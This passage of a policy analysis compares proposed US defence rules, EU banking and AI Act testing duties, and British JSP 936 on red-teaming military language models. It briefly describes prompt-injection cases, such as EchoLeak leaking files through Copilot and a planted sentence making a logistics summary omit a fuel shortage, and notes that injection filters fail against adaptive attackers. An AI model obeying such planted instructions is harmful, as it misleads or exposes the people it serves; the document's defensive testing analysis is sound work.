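President Trump added two directives in June. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, aims to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence, the Washington Examiner reports. The other, the national security memorandum, calls for contract clauses against material changes to AI systems. Those clauses alone would not require anyone to test a new version, so the policy under section 1512 should require a new test before a change is accepted.

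### The House bill: 30 days and adversarial testing

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft dated May 2026, comes closer to requiring red-teaming. It would create a framework for deploying new AI systems on department-wide platforms such as GenAI.mil, with the aim of doing so within 30 days of their public release. The framework would have to include "adversarial testing" and supply-chain checks.

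This requirement is stronger than anything in sections 1512 and 1513, but the draft would require the department only to establish the capability for such testing. It contains no requirement that every model undergo or pass the tests, or that anyone repeat them after an update. The framework would have to comply with existing testing rules, so the 30-day goal would not override them.

The 30 days would begin when the model is released to the public, even if the Pentagon's testers receive it later. If the vendor needed three weeks to prepare a government version, the testers would have nine days left. Software could run tens of thousands of trials in that time, but people would have little chance to invent new attacks, confirm which attacks succeeded and check whether a repair worked.

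The 30 days are a target, so an official who took 45 would not break the law. But the draft would require the chief digital and AI officer to measure how long each stage takes and report to Congress every year on progress towards the target. It would not require the officer to report how many attacks succeeded, so the office would have an obvious incentive to shorten the tests.

The draft would leave that officer's organisation, the Chief Digital and AI Office, responsible for both promoting and testing commercial AI. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

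To save time, the draft encourages officials to reuse evidence from earlier authorizations. That makes sense for the encryption on a server that has not changed, but it would be a mistake for a model's resistance to prompt injection, because that resistance can fall from one version to the next. The draft also requires a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status. If officials recorded each version's test results there, they could see which results had expired.

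### Reporting incidents

The House Armed Services Committee draft would also establish a programme for reporting, tracking and repairing AI faults across the department. Reportable incidents would include harm that a system has caused and behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. People would also have to report vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, so a flaw like EchoLeak would qualify even if it had no victims.

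An official would sort the reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or a local office. For faults in the first group, the department would need a written plan to correct them and proof that any repairs were in place before it continued to use the system. This is the strongest consequence in any of these provisions. For faults assigned to a single programme, the response would be discretionary, so the official's sorting would largely determine whether the department had to act. A weakness in one of GenAI.mil's models should clearly go in the first group.

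Under the draft, service members, civilian employees and contractors could not be punished for reporting in good faith. That should encourage the logistics officer to report a summary if he notices that it left out a fuel shortage. The draft doesn't extend this protection to independent researchers, although outsiders found both EchoLeak and the flaw in Cline's agent. The department could still accept their reports, but researchers might hesitate to probe a military system without similar protection.

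The programme would also need access to logs and information about the model. For GenAI.mil, the vendors hold some of that information, so the department would have to obtain access through its contracts. Annual reports from 2027 to 2031 would give Congress the number of incidents and the main trends in unclassified form. A rising number might mean that the systems had become less secure or that staff had learned to report problems, so Congress would also need details of the incidents.

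Another part of the draft would require new policies within a year for AI that influences decisions about the use of force, including systems for operational planning. It would also set timelines for reviewing approved uses. The Secretary would have to tell Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 which systems had been approved, restricted or suspended. The requirement covers only systems "intended" for these purposes, so officials might argue that it excludes GenAI.mil, even though the Army has used that system to write an operations order.

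### The Senate bill and an uncertain finish

The Senate committee's bill puts more emphasis on standard procedures. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the bill would make all the military services apply the Pentagon's Risk Management Framework consistently and would establish a department-wide system for using AI agents. Consistent procedures would help a vendor that now faces different demands from the Army and the Navy, but they could also spread a bad test to every service.

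Both bills would bring similar improvements in accountability. The House draft would make one official responsible for the security of the department's networks, while the Senate bill would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as chief information officer.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as more favourable to industry and the Senate as sometimes more rigid. The Senate version relies heavily on reports and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These restrictions give officials a personal reason to meet deadlines, but they could do so with a rushed policy.

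The bill that the House committee approved on 4 June included both AI programmes, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* confirms that the passed bill included the incident programme. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July.

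The midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers in the next Congress, have made the act's outcome harder to predict. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain and total defence spending as the largest dispute. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the defence budget at the same time. A disagreement unrelated to AI could therefore delay, change or remove the AI provisions.

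### The case for speed

People who want lighter rules argue that delay is a security risk. An armed force that spends months approving a model may face an opponent that already uses a better one. The force may also keep a less secure model in service, since some new versions, such as Claude Opus 5, resist prompt injection better than the ones they replace. Staff who tire of waiting may use unapproved products at home.

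These are good arguments against slow paperwork, but they support retesting more than skipping tests. A new version can also be weaker than the old one, as GPT-6.2's regressions showed, and a short set of tests on both would show which was safer.

The other argument is that rules favour large suppliers. A $110,000 assessment would cost a company with annual sales of $2 million 5.5% of its revenue, but the expense would be negligible for Google. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, complained that the rules were locking out start-ups and small manufacturers. If only a few large companies can afford to comply, the Pentagon will depend more on each of them, and a flaw in one company's model will affect more of the Pentagon's work.

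This argument is convincing for a ten-person company that makes a scheduling tool, but much less so for the companies whose language models run on GenAI.mil. Section 1513 already lets the department distinguish between them, because it requires narrowly tailored rules and gives priority to the most capable systems. The department could test the main models itself and let small companies that build on them reuse the results. Those companies would need to test only what they added, such as a connection to a parts database.

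### The case for firmer duties

Critics can point out that a duty to test has little effect without a set frequency, an independent tester or a consequence for failure. The department could probably claim to have met section 1512 if it tested GenAI.mil once, used the vendor's own results and kept the model in service whatever they showed. The act's broad wording also gives Congress little basis for complaint if the policy proves weak.

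The broad wording of the 2026 act is defensible. If Congress had listed specific attacks, vendors could have trained their models to resist those attacks, and the list would soon have been out of date. Technical staff can revise a policy much faster than Congress can amend a law. The department also needs the freedom to test a system that orders missile parts more thoroughly than one that answers questions about leave.

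Congress could require adversarial tests before deployment and after every material change to the model, its data or its tools, and leave the methods to the testers. It could also require that the testers not report to the office responsible for deployment. New attacks would not make either rule outdated, but requiring independent testers would be expensive while skilled testers are scarce. The shortage of CMMC assessors suggests that the second rule could also be hard to staff.

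To enforce its requirements, Congress could follow the model of section 1509 and withhold part of the money for expanding GenAI.mil until the department delivers its AI security policy and first test results. The limit should apply only to new users and new functions, because withholding money for security repairs would be self-defeating.

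## Compulsory adversarial testing elsewhere: European banks, general-purpose models and British defence

European financial regulators specify much of what the US defence acts leave out, including how often the largest institutions must undergo a simulated attack, who is qualified to carry it out and which authority approves the plan. The EU also requires adversarial testing of the most powerful AI models, and the British Ministry of Defence has a compulsory policy for its own AI. None of these regimes targets military language models, but they give some idea of which duties an authority can enforce.

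### Simulated attacks on European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. Its most demanding requirement is threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates real attackers and targets an institution's live systems. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected institutions to run these tests at least every three years, though the supervising authority can lengthen or shorten the interval for a particular institution.

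The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They cover clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest exchanges and insurers, banks that regulators class as systemically important, and payment companies that handled over €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt any of these institutions if its risks don't justify a test, and can require tests of other institutions whose risks do.

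A test begins when the authority notifies the bank. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the bank's systems. Outside researchers typically spend about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. They must propose at least one scenario that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The head of the control team then picks at least three scenarios. One of these may involve a threat not yet seen in practice, so a bank could use it to test how its AI assistant handles an instruction planted in a document it reads.

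The red team then attacks for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it information or access, known as a "leg-up", so that it does not spend three months on a mail filter without testing the systems behind it. In a military test, the control team could provide a leg-up by placing a hostile document directly in the collection that the model searches.

Attacks on live systems can crash them or destroy data, so the authority must approve the red team's plan, which lists permitted and forbidden methods. The testers report at least weekly, and the head of the control team can suspend the test. Afterwards the testers must remove any backdoors they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

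An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Banks that the EU classes as significant, including most of the largest, must always use external testers. Other institutions can use their own staff if the authority approves and those staff have worked there for a year, but they must hire external testers for every third test. The researchers who propose the scenarios must always be external.

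After the attack, the red team and the defenders write separate reports and replay the attack together. Once the authority has confirmed that the reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The rules set no deadline for finishing the repairs.

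The authority also issues an attestation that records the dates of the test, the functions it covered and whether the bank used its own testers. The test has no pass mark, so the attestation confirms only that the test was carried out properly, whatever the result.

### Time, labour and testers

The European Commission modelled these rules on TIBER-EU, a voluntary framework that the European Central Bank introduced in 2018. Experience with TIBER-EU led to the 12-week minimum and to the advice that at least two officials should oversee each test. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Its anonymised summaries describe fairly basic faults, such as weak passwords and poorly separated networks, at large firms with their own security departments. Those findings support testing in general, but they concern conventional systems rather than language models.

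The rules give no price for a test, but their minimum requirements allow a rough estimate of the labour. Three external testers working full time for 12 weeks would spend 36 person-weeks and two researchers would add eight, for a total of 44, excluding staff at the bank and the authority. A bank may take six months to define the scope, and the research, attack, reports and repair plan can add another 34 weeks. Together these take about 14 months, not counting time spent waiting for approvals.

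Qualified testers can be hard to find even in finance. The Commission accepts that a bank may be unable to hire people who meet all the criteria. In exceptional circumstances, the bank may use others if it records how it has reduced the added risk. This exception doesn't show how severe the shortage is. A defence ministry would have a smaller pool to choose from, because its testers would also need security clearances and experience with language models.

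A simulated attack also does not measure how often an attack works. If all three scenarios failed and were treated as independent trials, the testers could rule out only success rates above 63%. The exercise is useful because skilled people look for a complete route to something important, and thousands of automated prompts may miss that route.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from highly capable models that could affect the whole EU market or society. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

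The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token of training text puts the largest model in the 250-document experiment at about 2 × 10^22, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. The commercial models on GenAI.mil are almost certainly above it.

Article 55 doesn't set a testing interval or require an outside tester, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds further commitments. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, send the AI Office a report on each model and use independent evaluators. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025 and xAI signed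 only this chapter, so all three of GenAI.mil's vendors accepted these commitments. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order its withdrawal from the EU market. A 2026 amendment gave the AI Office further enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. It is too early to judge how strictly the office will use them.

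### What a military buyer gains from civilian tests

The AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The official reasons are that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law governs military activity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

The exclusion refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models, so a company that sells a model to civilian customers in the EU still has to test it, even if an army also uses it. A version built only for armed forces would probably be exempt. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which could make it unclear whether the exclusion covers an assistant that soldiers share with border police.

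The European Commission expects that a customer who adapts a civilian model will become its legal provider only in exceptional cases. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own manuals would therefore rarely be legally required to test the result, even without the military exclusion.

A military buyer can still benefit from the civilian tests. The developer has already paid for them, so a contract could require it to hand over the results for the exact version on offer and later incident reports. The buyer would have to get these from the developer because the AI Office must keep trade secrets and other information it receives confidential. The results would be most useful for assessing jailbreaks and whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, which are among the dangers the code covers.

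The tests are much less likely to cover the logistics officer's problem, because developers have to look for systemic risks, and a planted sentence that removes a fuel shortage from one summary is not one. A civilian test also can't cover the military's own filters, documents and tools, and it may be out of date once the vendor has tuned a government version. A ministry could use the results to decide which attacks to try first, but it would still have to test the system it runs.

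### JSP 936 in the British armed forces

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is an internal policy that covers British military AI from research to disposal. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommendations. The cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

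JSP 936 covers language models used in human resources and AI that helps plan operations or logistics. It excludes common office tools, giving Microsoft's Copilot as an example, when their output carries little risk. That is a poor test of exposure to prompt injection. An attacker using EchoLeak could have stolen files while an employee asked Copilot a harmless question, because the danger came from what Copilot could read, not from the importance of its answer. The policy leaves users responsible for security when they use such tools, but that would not have helped against EchoLeak.

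Each use of AI needs an ethical risk rating that combines likelihood and impact. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (one of its most senior civil servants) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation concerned, such as the Army.

The rating depends on the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". In the twelve-defence study, most safeguards did not work as intended once an attacker adapted to them. A team that trusts its vendor's injection filter could therefore rate a dangerous assistant as a minor risk and approve it locally. To avoid this, the ministry could count a safeguard towards the rating only after an adaptive test.

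JSP 936 requires teams to analyse data poisoning and misleading inputs, and to tell the person who owns the risk about any remaining weaknesses. Teams must also document the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties. Few suppliers of large commercial models could do that for text from the web. A supplier whose product contains other companies' software must offer "compelling arguments" that that software has not undermined confidence in the AI.

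The policy handles combined information better than the joint guidance led by the NSA. A model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data, and staff must consider whether combining the data requires a higher classification.

JSP 936 requires staff to test both old and new behaviour after an update, which the US acts do not. Testing must include realistic edge cases and show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs it was not designed for. Staff must also monitor performance at "an appropriate rate" and take a system out of use if it behaves unacceptably. But JSP 936 never mentions red-teaming, sets no minimum interval between tests, and does not expressly require anyone to attack the updated system adaptively.

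UK Defence Journal reports that each major part of the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, and that each must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement backed by evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. *JSP 936*, a page from a research project with the government's defence laboratory, noted in 2025 that the policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available. Money may also be a constraint. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for skills and technical assurance.

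### What could carry over to classified systems

| | DORA | AI Act, Article 55 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Notice from the authority to a selected institution | A model with systemic risk | Use of AI in a defence project, then each update |
| **Frequency** | At least every three years by default | No interval; the code expects assessment throughout the model's life | No interval; monitoring at "an appropriate rate" |
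| **Independence** | Outside testers always for significant banks, and at least every third test for others; the authority approves the plan | Developers test their own models; the code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | A separate team verifies machine-learning models; no outside tester required |
| **Disclosure** | Summary and repair plan to the authority | Reports to the AI Office, in confidence | Annual statement to a senior official |
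| **Sanction** | No attestation, and penalties set by member states | Fines, or withdrawal from the market | Withdrawal from use |

Secrecy does not justify exempting classified systems from adversarial testing. Banks already run their tests under code names and tell only people who need to know. An authority can also ask them to leave sensitive details out of their reports. A defence ministry could give legislators an attestation like DORA's, with the dates, scope and type of tester, and keep the successful attacks secret. The attestation should also record the model version.

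The requirement for outside approval could also carry over. An office that does not deploy AI could approve the plan, choose the date and receive the repair plan, provided its staff had the necessary clearances. Outside testers would be harder to arrange on top-secret networks, but a red team from another service could replace them if its members did not report to the system's owner. If the ministry copied the Commission's exception for unavailable testers, it would probably use it most of the time.

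Banks that depend on the same technology supplier can also hold a pooled test, which must include at least one scenario aimed at the supplier's own systems. Allied forces that buy the same model could pool their tests of an unclassified copy and share the cost, then each test their own documents and tools. Some countries would hesitate to reveal weaknesses to one another, so each could keep the results for its own systems private.

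DORA's three-year testing cycle would be too slow for language models. If the Pentagon had tested GenAI.mil at its launch in December 2025, the next test could wait until December 2028, although the platform moved to newer versions of Gemini within months. JSP 936's duty to retest after each update is a better trigger. But a 12-week attack on every version would make the House bill's 30-day target impossible to meet, so the long exercise should run on its own schedule, with shorter adversarial tests for each update.

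Live testing could carry over only in part. Testers could safely attack a live assistant that searches regulations, but they should attack a copy of one that can order fuel or move units. The copy should have the same permissions and connections as the original, or the test could miss the route a real attacker would take.

Fines would work against a vendor but not against a ministry, which would only move public money from one account to another. The more credible penalty for a ministry is the one in JSP 936, which is to lose the use of the system until someone has reviewed it.
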